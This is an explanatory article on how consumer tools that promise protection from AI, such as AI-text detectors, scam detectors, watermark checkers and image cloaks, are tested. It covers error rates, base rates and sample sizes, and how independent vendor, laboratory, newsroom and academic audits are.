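# Testing consumer tools that promise protection from AI: who audits them and what standards should apply

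## What the tools promise and what an audit has to establish

Consumer tools for protection against AI are apps, websites and programs meant to help protect people from the misuse of artificial intelligence. A teacher can paste in an essay to check whether a chatbot wrote it, and a reader can upload a photograph to check whether AI generated it. Other tools screen incoming phone messages for fraud, or alter a digital image of a painting before the artist posts it so that image generators fail to copy the style. Companies sell some of these tools, while universities and AI developers give others away. Much of the advertising relies on a single percentage. An audit has to establish what the maker counted to get that percentage and whether it would hold for the people who rely on the tool.

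### Four kinds of tool

Detectors of AI-written text use the wording of a passage to classify it as written by a person or by a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). Pangram, one of the best known, is a neural network that its maker trained on a large collection of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. On its home page, *AI Detector*, the company advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy" and calls the tool "3rd-Party Verified".

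Deepfake and scam detectors do a similar job for recordings and messages. A deepfake is a picture or recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a person doing or saying something they didn't. McAfee's Scam Detector, included with the company's antivirus subscriptions, checks texts and emails for signs of fraud, and video soundtracks for signs that AI generated or altered them. McAfee says the tool is more than 99% accurate on text messages.

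Watermark and provenance checkers look for something that a generator, camera or editing program deliberately left in the file. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output for a matching checker to detect. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, about its origin and edits. Google's AI models add a watermark called SynthID to the images, video and audio they produce, and anyone signed in to Google's Gemini app can upload a file to check for it. The app also reads Content Credentials, an industry format for provenance records. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the watermark check so far recognises only content from Google's own tools, so a picture without SynthID may still come from another company's generator.

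Cloaking tools make small changes to a person's images or recordings before publication so that AI systems misread them or cannot imitate them. Glaze, free software from the University of Chicago, alters a painting so that it looks much the same to people but an AI model detects a very different style. In the Chicago team's own example, the model detects a style like Jackson Pollock's in a realistic charcoal portrait.

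### A verdict today and protection for years

Detectors and checkers give a verdict when someone submits an item. A tester can collect items of known origin, run them through the tool and count the right and wrong verdicts. The count may be out of date within months, but the maker can also update the tool, and the next check will use the new version. Watermarks complicate testing a little, because the generator adds the signal when it makes the picture, and the signal has to survive whatever people do to the file afterwards. Google says that SynthID usually survives rescaling, recolouring and compression but may not survive many alterations. A tester can make those alterations and check whether the watermark is still detectable.

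A tool that cloaks faces has to withstand recognition systems that do not yet exist when the user posts the image. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) explains why. The user alters a photograph once and publishes it, but whoever collects it can keep it and try it with every later recognition system, including those built with that cloak in mind. Old pictures stay useful because faces change slowly, and a system trained on photographs of someone at 20 can reliably recognise the same person at 30. An update to the cloaking tool helps only with pictures posted afterwards. The user has no access to the collector's system, so never finds out whether the cloak worked.

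Even if an auditor tests a cloak against every system on the market and it holds, the test supports, at most, a dated claim that names the systems the cloak withstood. Glaze's makers call the tool "not a permanent solution" on their website, and their slides for a 2023 conference of USENIX, a computing association, listed "not future-proof" among the risks they had considered.

### Ground truth

Scoring a detector requires ground truth, which means knowing reliably, without relying on the tool, where each test item came from. Testers can generate the AI-written text themselves. For human writing, they usually use older texts, because anything published before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 is very unlikely to have been written with a language model. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages from before 2020. Epoch AI, a research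 group that tested three detectors in June 2026, used 495 passages by 99 authors from before 2022 and checked each one against an archived copy of its source.

Recent writing offers no such guarantee. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero, on the abstracts of published academic papers. Neither flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015. On abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Some of those flags may be errors and some may have caught scholars who used a chatbot, but there is no way to tell which from the abstracts, so Karr and colleagues report "flag rates" for the later years rather than false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could check for false alarms on university admissions essays from before ChatGPT, but could not estimate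 how much AI writing the detectors missed, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI.

A tool's own verdict cannot fill this gap. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects to a Pangram case study with the headline claim that AI is writing prize-winning fiction, because the only support for that claim is Pangram's scores.

Old text has a weakness too, because a detector's maker may have trained it on the same public archives that the tester draws on, and the test would then overstate the tool's accuracy. Bender is suspicious for this sort of reason of Pangram's report of zero false alarms on 25,996 student essays, since perfect results usually point to a fault in the set-up. That suspicion is fair in general, but outsiders have found similar results for Pangram. Epoch AI found no false alarms on its 495 passages, and *Large Language Model Turnover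 Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports one on 5,000 scientific abstracts. Both samples consisted of old published text, though, so they make such overlap less likely but don't rule it out.

### Two errors behind one number

A tester who has the ground truth can count two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of genuine or human-made items that a detector wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of AI-made, manipulated or fraudulent items that it misses. Suppose two detectors each judge the same 100 human-written and 100 AI-written texts.

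| | Human-written texts wrongly flagged | AI-written texts missed | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 9 of 100 (false positive rate 9%) | 1 of 100 (false negative rate 1%) | 190 of 200 | 95% |
| Detector B | 1 of 100 (false positive rate 1%) | 9 of 100 (false negative rate 9%) | 190 of 200 | 95% |

Both makers could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. A school would wrongly accuse about nine in every hundred honest students if it used Detector A, and about one if it used Detector B. Someone mainly worried about missing fakes might reasonably prefer A.

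Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of items the user checks that really are AI-made, manipulated or fraudulent. The table uses a base rate of one half. When nearly everything checked is human-written, A's accuracy falls towards 91% and B's rises towards 99%, though neither detector has changed. McAfee also reports that Scam Detector flags about 1.5% of the text messages it analyses. If scams are roughly that rare, a program that never flagged anything would be right more than 98% of the time, so McAfee's accuracy figure of "greater than 99%" is less impressive than it looks.

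Sometimes "accuracy" covers only one of the two errors. Pangram lists accuracy figures for 26 AI models, with 99.7% overall, but every sample behind those figures is AI-written. Accuracy here is therefore 100% minus the false negative rate, and a program that labelled every text as AI would score 100%. Pangram also publishes results on human writing, but on separate pages. Bender objects to this separation because a reader who sees only one page learns about only one of the errors.

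The two rates are linked through the threshold, the score above which a detector reports a positive result. Detectors typically compute a score first and turn it into a verdict afterwards. If *s* is the score and *τ* the threshold, Jabarian and Imas define the two rates like this:

- false positive rate = the probability that *s* ≥ *τ*, given that a human wrote the text
- false negative rate = the probability that *s* < *τ*, given that an AI wrote it

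As the threshold *τ* rises, the false positive rate falls or stays the same, and the false negative rate rises or stays the same. A detector's error rates therefore depend on the threshold, and a poor choice can make a good detector perform badly. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detection in Kazakh, reports that a detector trained for the language ranked human and machine text well but still flagged 7.6% of human passages at the default threshold of 0.5.

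Buyers often cannot see the threshold. Jabarian and Imas note that vendors of text detectors do not disclose their thresholds to customers who query the tools. McAfee lets users choose between High, Balanced and Low sensitivity, which in effect moves the threshold, but it does not say which setting its accuracy figure applies to.

Tests also differ in how they score the verdict "mixed", which some detectors return for text they judge to be part human and part AI. Epoch AI had language models imitate particular authors and counted a "mixed" verdict on the results as a miss, since no human had written any of the text. Counting it as a catch would have cut Pangram's miss rate on those passages from 10.1% to 6.1%. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), which tested a later version of Pangram, instead counted AI-assisted text as half AI. Each rule is defensible,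 but the choice changes the result by several points, so readers cannot compare tests without knowing which rule each one used.

### Benchmark, audit, adaptive test, certificate

A benchmark is a fixed collection of items with known answers that anybody can use to score several tools in the same way. Benchmarks are good for ranking tools but much weaker for predicting how a tool will perform on other material. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models rewrite scientific abstracts and sent 400 rewrites from each to version 3.3.2 of Pangram's AI-text detector. The detector missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. A benchmark built on only one of these two models would have made the detector look either good or close to useless, depending on the model. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September 2026, so even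 the full set of results describes a product that customers can no longer use.

An audit is independent if the tool's maker does not control its samples, method or publication. Epoch AI's test, which meets this definition, found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero and 19 among 495 passages for a third detector, Originality.ai. All three caught nearly all the passages that language models wrote from a plain request, but missed between 10% and 18% of those in which the models imitated an author's style. An independent test can still be narrow. Epoch AI states that it tried one method of evasion, on passages of about 500 words, with each detector at its default setting.

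In an adaptive test, the testers know how the tool works and try to defeat it, as a determined opponent would. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran one on two face-cloaking tools and defeated both. One successful attack refutes a promise of protection, but a failed attack shows only that these testers did not find a way through with the time and skill they had. An adaptive test is still the most important test for a tool that faces an adversary, and scammers and photo scrapers are adversaries in a way that most students are not. Makers sometimes have a reason to make adaptive testing difficult. The University of Chicago team keeps Glaze's code closed to hinder adaptive attacks, which also hinders outside auditors.

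Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a named version of a product met stated requirements, so its value depends on those requirements. The industry coalition behind Content Credentials, for example, keeps a list of products that conform to its requirements for handling provenance records. Google warns that Gemini may not treat records from products outside that list as valid or trusted. However, conformity does not establish a product's error rate, and Google says Content Credentials cannot tell a user whether a picture is definitely AI-generated.

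Pangram uses the phrase "3rd-Party Verified" for research at the universities of Maryland and Chicago, not for a certification. Jabarian and Imas, at Chicago, found that Pangram's error rates were close to zero. However, they tested the 2025 version on text from four AI models of that time and did not expect the results to stay constant. They wanted routine public audits, similar to stress tests for banks. Awards are weaker evidence still. McAfee cites awards for Scam Detector, including one for consumer impact and responsible use of AI, as the view of "independent judges", but a buyer cannot learn from them how often the product misses scams or flags legitimate messages.

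Even sound error rates don't measure how people behave once they trust a tool. False assurance is confidence in a protection that does not work as believed, which leads people to take risks or make decisions they would otherwise avoid. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe someone who values privacy and would have kept their photographs offline, but posts them because a cloaking tool seems to make it safe. When the cloak fails, that person has less privacy than if the tool had never existed. An auditor therefore has to find out what people think the tool does, as well as what it does. Glaze's makers anticipated this problem and listed "could be misunderstood" alongside "not future-proof" among the tool's risks.

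## Turning an advertised claim into a testable one

A tester cannot check a claim like "99.98% accurate" without first defining its terms. Before collecting any texts, the tester must write down what counts as a positive, whose writing the claim covers, how long and how clean the texts are, which version of the product is being tested, what threshold it uses and what kind of opponent it has to withstand. The definition of a positive comes first, because nobody can label the test items without it. The examples below are detectors of AI-written text, but the same steps apply to other detectors with small changes. For voice recordings, the tester would specify duration and compression instead of word count.

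### What counts as a positive

A person can write a text alone, have a chatbot write it, or share the work with one. A school that bans AI outright wants a detector to flag any AI involvement, but a school that allows help with grammar doesn't want it to flag a student's own essay that a chatbot has tidied up.

A detector's false positive rate can vary greatly depending on which labels count as a flag. When Pangram (2025) launched version 3.0 of its detector, it reported that the tool labelled 0.0064% of human-written essays as fully AI-generated, 0.013% as moderately AI-assisted and 0.14% as lightly AI-assisted. About 1 human-written essay in 15,000 is flagged if only the first label counts, compared with about 1 in 630 if all three do. The definition also varied between customers, because free users by default saw moderately assisted text labelled as AI-generated and lightly assisted text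 labelled as human, while subscribers saw the full set of labels.

In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) measured how much a detector's score depends on the definition of AI text. They had 99 people write essays and scientific texts in an editor, at first alone and then with a built-in language model. The editor logged every edit and every request to the model, so the researchers knew which words came from the person, which from the model, and what the person had asked for. They excluded texts with long passages pasted from elsewhere and kept 362, about three quarters of them written partly with the model. They then scored ten detectors, including GPTZero and Pangram, against several definitions.

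| What counts as a positive | GPTZero, false positive rate | Pangram, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A whole text, if AI wrote at least half of it | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| A sentence, if AI wrote at least half of it | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| An AI-written sentence that answers the task directly or carries a key idea | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| An AI-written sentence that came from a request for more than polishing | 54.3% | 60.1% |

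The last three rows use the same sentences but differ in which flags count as correct. Suppose a student asks the model to polish a clumsy sentence and it replaces most of the words. Flagging that sentence is correct under the second row's definition, which treats it as written by AI, but a false positive under the last row's, which treats the help as allowed. Detectors analyze only the finished text, which doesn't show what the student asked for.

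These rates are far higher than any the vendors advertise, but they do not measure how often students who did not use AI are flagged. Dycke and colleagues counted every verdict other than "human" as a flag, so a text that was 40% AI-written and labeled "mixed" counted as a false positive, even though the label was fairly accurate. They also counted each sentence for which GPTZero returned no verdict as an error. For the last two rows, a language model labeled the sentences that broke the rules, and its labels matched those of human annotators closely but not perfectly.

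Even within one definition, someone has to choose what share of AI words makes a text "AI-written". Dycke and colleagues varied this threshold for a simple open detector and tracked its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of AI texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Between thresholds of 10% and 50%, the range they consider typical for real policies, the score changed by 0.07 on their own texts and by as much as 0.8 on another collection.

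Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran into the same problem with AI-edited writing. Their benchmarks label any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even in a set where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram's detector, however, reports AI assistance only above a certain amount of editing. The team, which includes a Pangram employee, did not score version 4.1 of the detector on such text. This was fairer than marking it wrong for using a different definition, but it leaves buyers who care about edited text without a figure.

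### Whose writing, and in what condition

Next the tester has to specify the population of texts. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector's false positive rate was 0.01% on long English creative writing and 0.49% on poetry, so an overall rate depends heavily on how many poems are in the sample. The paper also warns that lists, instructions, tables of contents and dense equations are more prone to false flags. A school should test on coursework, and a publisher on manuscripts. The US Federal Trade Commission's case against the detector company Workado centered on a mismatch between academic writing and other kinds of text.

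A claim should also state the range of text lengths it covers. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum of 75 words for that version, while GPTZero accepts 250 characters, or roughly 50 words. *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking* (Adam and Cui) discloses that GPTZero's staff applied their own minimum to every detector when they compared theirs with its rivals. In that test, GPTZero caught 99.0% of AI-written product reviews and Pangram caught 86.6%, while on essays they caught 100% and 99.8%. Some of the gap on reviews may come from texts shorter than Pangram recommends. Someone who screens short reviews should still take the gap seriously, but a teacher checking essays can probably ignore it.

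Stray formatting can also change a tool's verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that removing leftover formatting codes, headers and essay questions before the main analysis changed the label on 1,015 essays, or 2.7%, and 865 of those went from AI to not AI. A test on clean text will therefore make a tool look more accurate than it is for users who upload PDFs with the headers still in place. The tester should prepare files the way users do, or report results for both versions.

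### Version, threshold and opponent

A claim about a detector's accuracy needs a version number, a test date and a list of the AI models that wrote the test texts, because accuracy can change quickly. Adam and Cui rightly complain that academic papers often leave out the detector's version. Pangram released version 3.3 on 13 May 2026, changed how the tool divides documents of more than 450 words on 15 May, and shipped a bug fix that altered up to 3% of predictions on 18 May. Its false positive rate on 12,769 poems fell from 3.50% with version 3.1 in January to 0.49% with version 3.3 in May, or from about 447 wrong flags to 63. Error rates can also change without an update to the tool. Pangram acknowledged that in the weeks before version 3.3, some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had passed as human.

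A testable claim should state the score threshold along with the software version. In Pangram 3.3, a score of 0.25 or less means human and 0.75 or more means AI, with two grades of AI assistance in between. Pangram rescaled the scores for that release, so a school that had set its threshold at 0.5 on an earlier version could not assume that 0.5 still meant the same thing.

The last item is the opponent the tool was tested against. Some students paste in whatever the chatbot gives them, and others first run it through a humanizer, a program that rewrites AI text to escape detection. In GPTZero's own tests, its detector caught 99.6% of ordinary AI text and 91.8% of text that had gone through paraphrasing tools or humanizers. GPTZero also tested a competitor, Pangram 3.2, whose rate fell from 95.7% to 68.1%. GPTZero trains its detector on paraphrased and humanized text, and Adam and Cui do not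 say whether the test used humanizers that were new to it. If an advertisement doesn't name the opponent, it is safest to assume the figure covers only text straight from the chatbot.

### What the advertised figures leave out

Karr and colleagues collected vendors' claims between December 2025 and May 2026, including Pangram's 99.98% accuracy and GPTZero's 0.08% false positive rate. Pangram has since moved to version 4, which caught 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flagged 0.0041% of human writing in the company's benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

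| Advertised figure | What stands behind it | What a tester would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.0: 99.98% accuracy in detecting AI-generated text | A company test; the announcement also breaks down the verdicts on human essays | How many texts? Which AI models and prompts? How long were the texts, and had anyone edited them? |
| Pangram 4: 99.66% caught, 0.0041% wrongly flagged | Company benchmarks, as The Decoder reports them | What mix of text types? Does an "AI-assisted" verdict on human writing count as an error? |
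| GPTZero 4.3b: 0.08% false positive rate | 1,000 human texts in each of four categories, with "mixed" verdicts counted as AI | How did the company pick the texts from its own database? It does not publish the texts for three of the four categories |

GPTZero publishes enough data to recalculate its false positive rate. Its rates for the four categories correspond to one false positive among academic reviews, two among product reviews, and none among essays or creative writing. The total is three errors in 4,000 texts, or 0.075%, which rounds to 0.08%. Grammarly's detector has the same rounded rate in that comparison but caught only 76.5% of the AI text. A different GPTZero page, which compares the tool with Originality.ai on 3,000 samples, gives GPTZero a false positive rate of 0.24%, three times the rate in the first comparison.

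A vendor's arithmetic is worth redoing. If half the texts are human, accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of human texts correctly passed. In GPTZero's humanizer test, Originality.ai has a catch rate of 57.3% and no false positives, which should give an accuracy of about 79%. Adam and Cui report an accuracy of 57.3%, which would be correct if Originality.ai's count included no human texts.

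With Pangram's figures, the simpler question is which one applies. A software company's blog, eesel AI's *Pangram 4*, reports that after the July launch Pangram's site still claimed 99.98% accuracy, alongside "99.9%+" and "over 99%", though another vendor's blog is a weak source for what the site said. Pangram (2026) gave a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 in its press release for version 4, but about 1 in 24,000 in its benchmarks for that version. The headline catch rate fell from 99.98% to 99.66%, even though the company says the detector got much better. The most likely explanation is that the test got harder, which a buyer couldn't tell from the percentages alone.

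### How many flags are wrong

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. A teacher checks 1,000 texts, of which 100 are AI-written. The detector correctly flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 human texts. So 9 of its 99 flags, or about 9%, are wrong.

Now suppose only 10 of the 1,000 are AI-written. The detector catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the 990 human texts, so about 52% of the flags are wrong. The detector is no worse than before, but most of the people it flags are now innocent. In general, with base rate *b*, false positive rate *f* and false negative rate *m*,

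share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *m*)*b*]

This effect typically does not show up in vendors' tests, because they use about as many AI texts as human ones. GPTZero reports that 99.93% of its flags were correct on such a mix. If only 1% of the texts were AI-written, the same error rates would make about 7% of its flags wrong.

The teacher usually doesn't know the base rate, and it can change quickly. In the admissions data, GPTZero confidently labelled 0.3% or less of essays as AI-written in each cycle before ChatGPT, when almost every flag was an error. By 2025 it confidently labelled 29.4% as AI-written, so errors would be a tiny fraction of flags. An auditor should report the share of flags that are wrong at two or three plausible base rates and let the buyer pick the closest.

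### How many texts a test needs

A detector that makes no mistakes on 50 human texts may still have a false positive rate of several per cent. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, or 6% for 50 texts. This is the 95% upper limit, because if the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no errors would be less than 5%.

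A tester therefore needs about 600 human-written texts with no false positives to show that the false positive rate is below 0.5%, a cap that Jabarian and Imas consider for strict policies. Supporting GPTZero's 0.08% takes about 3,750 such texts, and Pangram 4's 0.0041% takes about 73,000. If there are false positives, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. GPTZero's three errors in 4,000 texts are thus compatible with a true rate of almost 0.2%.

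Epoch AI found no false flags from Pangram or GPTZero on 495 passages, which rules out only false-flag rates above about 0.6%. Pangram also had no false flags on 91 essays by non-native English writers, who have good reason to worry about them, but that sample rules out only rates above roughly 3%. Desai and colleagues found none from Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English documents, which lowers the limit to 0.03%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports two flags from Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages that served as a control for human writing. The advertised rate of 0.0041% would produce about 0.8 flags on average in a sample that size, and chance alone would produce two or more about one time in five.

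Some statistical software gives a falsely reassuring answer when a test finds no errors. Karr and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0% to 0% for their 306 older abstracts, none of which was flagged. They used a bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the observed results, so if those results contain no errors, the new samples can't either. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 1%.

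The rule also assumes that the texts are independent, but Epoch AI took five passages from each of 99 authors. A detector that has trouble with one author's style may well flag several of that author's passages. In the extreme case where each author's passages either all pass or all fail, the effective sample is 99 and the limit is 3%. Using one text per author avoids this problem.

### Checking the same person many times

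A false positive rate per essay understates the risk to a student who hands in many essays. At a rate of 1%, a student who hands in eight honest essays has a 7.7% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁸), if the errors are independent.

Errors may not be independent, because the same person wrote all eight essays, perhaps in the same stiff style and from the same template. The chance that an honest student gets at least one flag is then between 1%, if a student's essays all pass or all fail together, and 8%, if no student gets more than one flag. The total number of false flags stays the same, so when errors cluster, fewer honest students are flagged but some are flagged repeatedly. A teacher who treats a second flag as confirmation of the first will be wrong about those students.

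In the 2020 admissions cycle, before ChatGPT, Pangram labelled 1.4% of essays "AI" or "mixed". With five essays per applicant, 6.3% of applicants had at least one such essay, compared with the 6.8% expected if errors were independent. In 2022, it labelled 2.8% of essays this way, affecting 11.9% of applicants, compared with an expected 13.2%. Errors clustered slightly at most, and the gap is within the margin of error in both years. However, these essays covered different topics, so the result might not hold for eight lab reports written on one template. The definition of a positive mattered far more than clustering. Counting only the "AI" label reduces the share of applicants with a false flag in 2020 from 6.3% to 0.2%.

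### A completed claim sheet

The sheet below is for Marlow 2.1, an imaginary detector for schools. The testers filled in every entry up to and including the sample before running the tool, so they could not adjust the definitions to suit the results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advertised claim | "99.9% accurate at detecting AI essays" |
| Testable claim | Marlow 2.1 flags fewer than 0.5% of essays that students wrote without AI, and catches more than 90% of essays that a chatbot wrote from the assignment question |
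| Positive | A chatbot wrote the whole essay. The testers report AI-edited essays separately, with no pass mark |
| "Mixed" verdicts | An error on either kind of essay: a false flag on a human one, a miss on an AI one |
| Population | English coursework in history and literature by students aged 16 to 18, including second-language writers |
| Length and preparation | 300 to 1,500 words; PDFs as students submitted them, headers included |
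| Version and date | 2.1, tested 2 to 6 November 2026; the result lapses when the maker changes the detector |
| Threshold | 0.80, the default, which schools cannot change |
| Opponent | A student who pastes in the chatbot's answer unaltered; no humanizer |
| Ground truth | Human essays from school archives dated before November 2022; AI essays that the testers generated with four current models |
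| Sample | 1,200 human essays, one per student, and 600 AI essays |
| False positives | 1 in 1,200 (0.08%); 95% upper limit 0.4%. Pass |
| Misses | 42 in 600 (7%); 95% upper limit about 9%. Pass |
| Flags that are wrong, using the 0.4% limit | About 4% if one essay in ten is AI-written; about 30% if one in a hundred is |
| Eight essays per student, using the 0.4% limit | At most about 3% of honest students get a false flag |
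| Not covered | Other languages, translated work, poems, lists, humanized text |
| Advertised figure | Not supported: Marlow judged 1,757 of the 1,800 essays correctly, or 97.6% |

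## Who tests these tools now, and how independent they are

Marlow's testers chose their own essays, fixed the rules beforehand and were free to publish a result the maker disliked. Few real testers can do all three. Companies test their own tools, and university researchers, commercial laboratories, newsrooms, consumer organisations and governments test some of them from outside. The usual arrangements are as follows, though individual tests differ.

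| Tester | Who pays | Who picks the samples | Who grants access | Who can stop publication | Consumer version tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | Sometimes |
| University or non-profit researchers | Universities, grants, donors | The researchers | The vendor, through an ordinary or bulk account | Normally nobody outside the team | Often the same detector through a different interface |
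| Laboratory, commissioned review | The vendor under review | The laboratory, on agreed terms | The vendor | Depends on the contract | Yes |
| Laboratory, comparative test | The laboratory or several vendors | The laboratory, sometimes after vendors' objections | The laboratory installs the product | Sometimes a vendor, for its own results | Yes |
| Newsroom | The outlet, which may also earn from vendors | The journalist | Anyone can download or subscribe | The editor | Yes |
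| Consumer organisation | Members and subscribers | The organisation | Anyone can buy the product | The organisation | Yes |
| Government | Taxpayers | The agency | Vendors volunteer their systems | The agency | Rarely |

### Vendors and researchers

A vendor that tests its own product controls the whole test, including whether the result is published. It can run several tests and publish only the best result, and outsiders cannot tell. Vendors' tests are still worth reading, partly because of their size. To support the false positive rate that Pangram advertises for version 4, a test needs several times as many human-written texts as even the large study of AI-generated web content used. The vendor may be the only party with enough texts to measure very small error rates, so it would help most if vendors published their texts or let someone else choose them.

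University and non-profit researchers usually choose their own samples and publish without asking the vendor, but they depend on the vendor for access when a tool runs on its servers, as text detectors normally do. The company receives every text the researchers submit, so it could notice a test and close their account. The downloadable version of Glaze runs on the artist's own computer, so its makers cannot watch or stop a tester who cloaks ten thousand pictures with it.

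Some research teams include an employee of the company whose tool they are testing, as Desai and colleagues did with Pangram. This can prevent mistakes such as testing with the wrong settings, and one co-author does not control a study. Still, the team's finding of no false flags is somewhat weaker evidence than the same finding from a team with no such tie.

Researchers may also test something slightly different from what the public uses. Anyone scoring thousands of texts will probably use a programming interface that returns raw scores, while a teacher sees a label on a web page. Free users and subscribers may also see different labels, as with Pangram 3.0, so a study based on one set could misdescribe what the other group saw.

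### Commissioned reviews and comparative tests

Commercial security laboratories have tested antivirus software for decades, and some now test scam detectors. *Single Product Tests and Reviews*, a list on the website of the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives, includes a 2025 review of McAfee's Scam Detector and a 2026 review of Trend Micro's ScamCheck, an app that checks suspicious messages. The laboratory labels each review as commissioned by the product's maker.

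AV-Comparatives describes commissioned reviews as a way to help vendors improve their software, which is a reasonable service, and a laboratory with many clients has a reputation to protect. But the vendor decides whether to order a review and of which product, so a vendor whose internal tests look bad can choose not to order one. Commissioned reviews would therefore make the market as a whole look better than it is, even if the laboratory conducted every one scrupulously. To judge such a review in an advertisement, a reader needs to know how many legitimate messages it included and whether the contract allowed the laboratory to publish a bad result.

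The same laboratory also runs tests with no single sponsor. According to AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test (Nov-2025)*, at least three vendors supported that test, and the laboratory did not announce the dates in advance, so vendors could not prepare for them. The test measured how many phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords and card numbers) each antivirus program, browser or VPN caught, and how many genuine pages it wrongly flagged. This arrangement is more independent, but the test covers an older and narrower problem. A product can block phishing pages very well and still fail to detect a romance scam conducted through messages.

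Artifact Security's *Scam & Phishing Evaluation H1 2026* (2026), another laboratory's test plan, comes much closer to what people buy these apps for. It covers consumer products from Gen Digital (which owns Norton), McAfee, Bitdefender, Trend Micro, Malwarebytes and F-Secure. The laboratory leaves each product at its default settings and may run it on Windows, Mac, Android and Apple's mobile devices. The scams include deepfake impersonation, fake job offers, romance scams and fraudulent shops. The laboratory builds its scenarios from real samples and its own variations on them. All samples are in English. Artifact Security funds the test with its own money.

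Vendors still have considerable influence over what the public reads. Under the plan's timetable, they see the preliminary results, the full scoring sheet and the details of the scenarios two weeks before the final report. They can object to a scenario, which the laboratory may then drop, and they can opt out of publication.

Some vendor objections are fair, because a laboratory can make mistakes, such as treating a clumsy but honest shop as a fake one, and vendors are well placed to spot them. But a vendor has a reason to object only to the scenarios its product failed. If a product catches 80 of 100 scams and its maker gets 10 of the 20 misses struck out, the catch rate rises from 80% to 89%. Opting out also makes the overall results look better. Suppose six products catch 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 60% and 40% of the scams. Their average is 75%, but if the two worst withdraw, readers see an average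 of 87.5%. The laboratory could easily fix most of this by reporting how many scenarios it excluded, at whose request, and how many vendors opted out.

Artifact Security also sells vendors troubleshooting help and the use of its report and awards. It states in the plan that it has identified no conflicts of interest. A laboratory that earns money when a vendor wants to advertise a result does have a conflict, though a common one that disclosure makes easier to judge. The plan also has a more practical gap, because it lists eight kinds of scam but no category of legitimate messages. Scoring is covered in a separate methodology document, so a buyer would need to check there whether and how the test counts false alarms.

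### Newsrooms and consumer organisations

Journalists test the tools as the public gets them. For *We tested 4 popular scam-detection apps. Here's what actually worked*, reporters at KSL, a Utah news company, and Earl Foote, who runs an IT consultancy, tried McAfee Scam Detector, Trend Micro ScamCheck, Norton Genie and Bitdefender Scamio. Only Norton Genie flagged their phishing email. All four apps recognised a fake bank call, but the reporters had pasted in a written description of it, so they did not test whether the apps can recognise a cloned voice. No app passed all the text-message tests, and the apps did worse with screenshots than with pasted text. Norton Genie and McAfee gave a clear warning about a long story involving an injured sister and a request for $2,500, while ScamCheck could not process the whole message.

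KSL also found problems that a laboratory might overlook, such as character limits, freezing and the need to upload the same item several times. These matter to a frightened 80-year-old at least as much as a few points of accuracy. But the test is close to useless for measuring error rates, because it used only a handful of messages and KSL gives neither their total number nor the versions of the apps. KSL also marked Scamio down for calling items "likely suspicious" and never definite scams. Another tester could fairly have counted those warnings as correct, because somebody who gets one will probably not send the money.

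Trend Micro's *TrendLife Awarded “AI Safety Solution of the Year” for ScamCheck App* (2026) publicises a prize from AI Breakthrough, a market intelligence company. But when KSL tested the app, it missed the phishing email and flagged a genuine Amazon order confirmation as a scam. KSL tested too few messages to show that ScamCheck is a bad product, but the prize, like McAfee's awards, provides no evidence about the errors a product makes.

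A good result from a small test deserves the same caution. For Tom's Guide's *I tried 3 AI-powered scam detectors to help keep me safe online*, the reviewer put together three scams, and Bitdefender's Scam Copilot caught them all, taking nearly 30 seconds on each. An app that misses half of all scams would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

Money can also influence what a publication chooses to review. TechRepublic's *UK to Unveil ‘World-First’ Deepfake Detection Plan* (2026) carries the site's standard notice that it may earn money from vendors through affiliate links or sponsorship. TechRepublic says this can affect where products appear but not the content of its reviews. Readers cannot check whether the reviews are unaffected.

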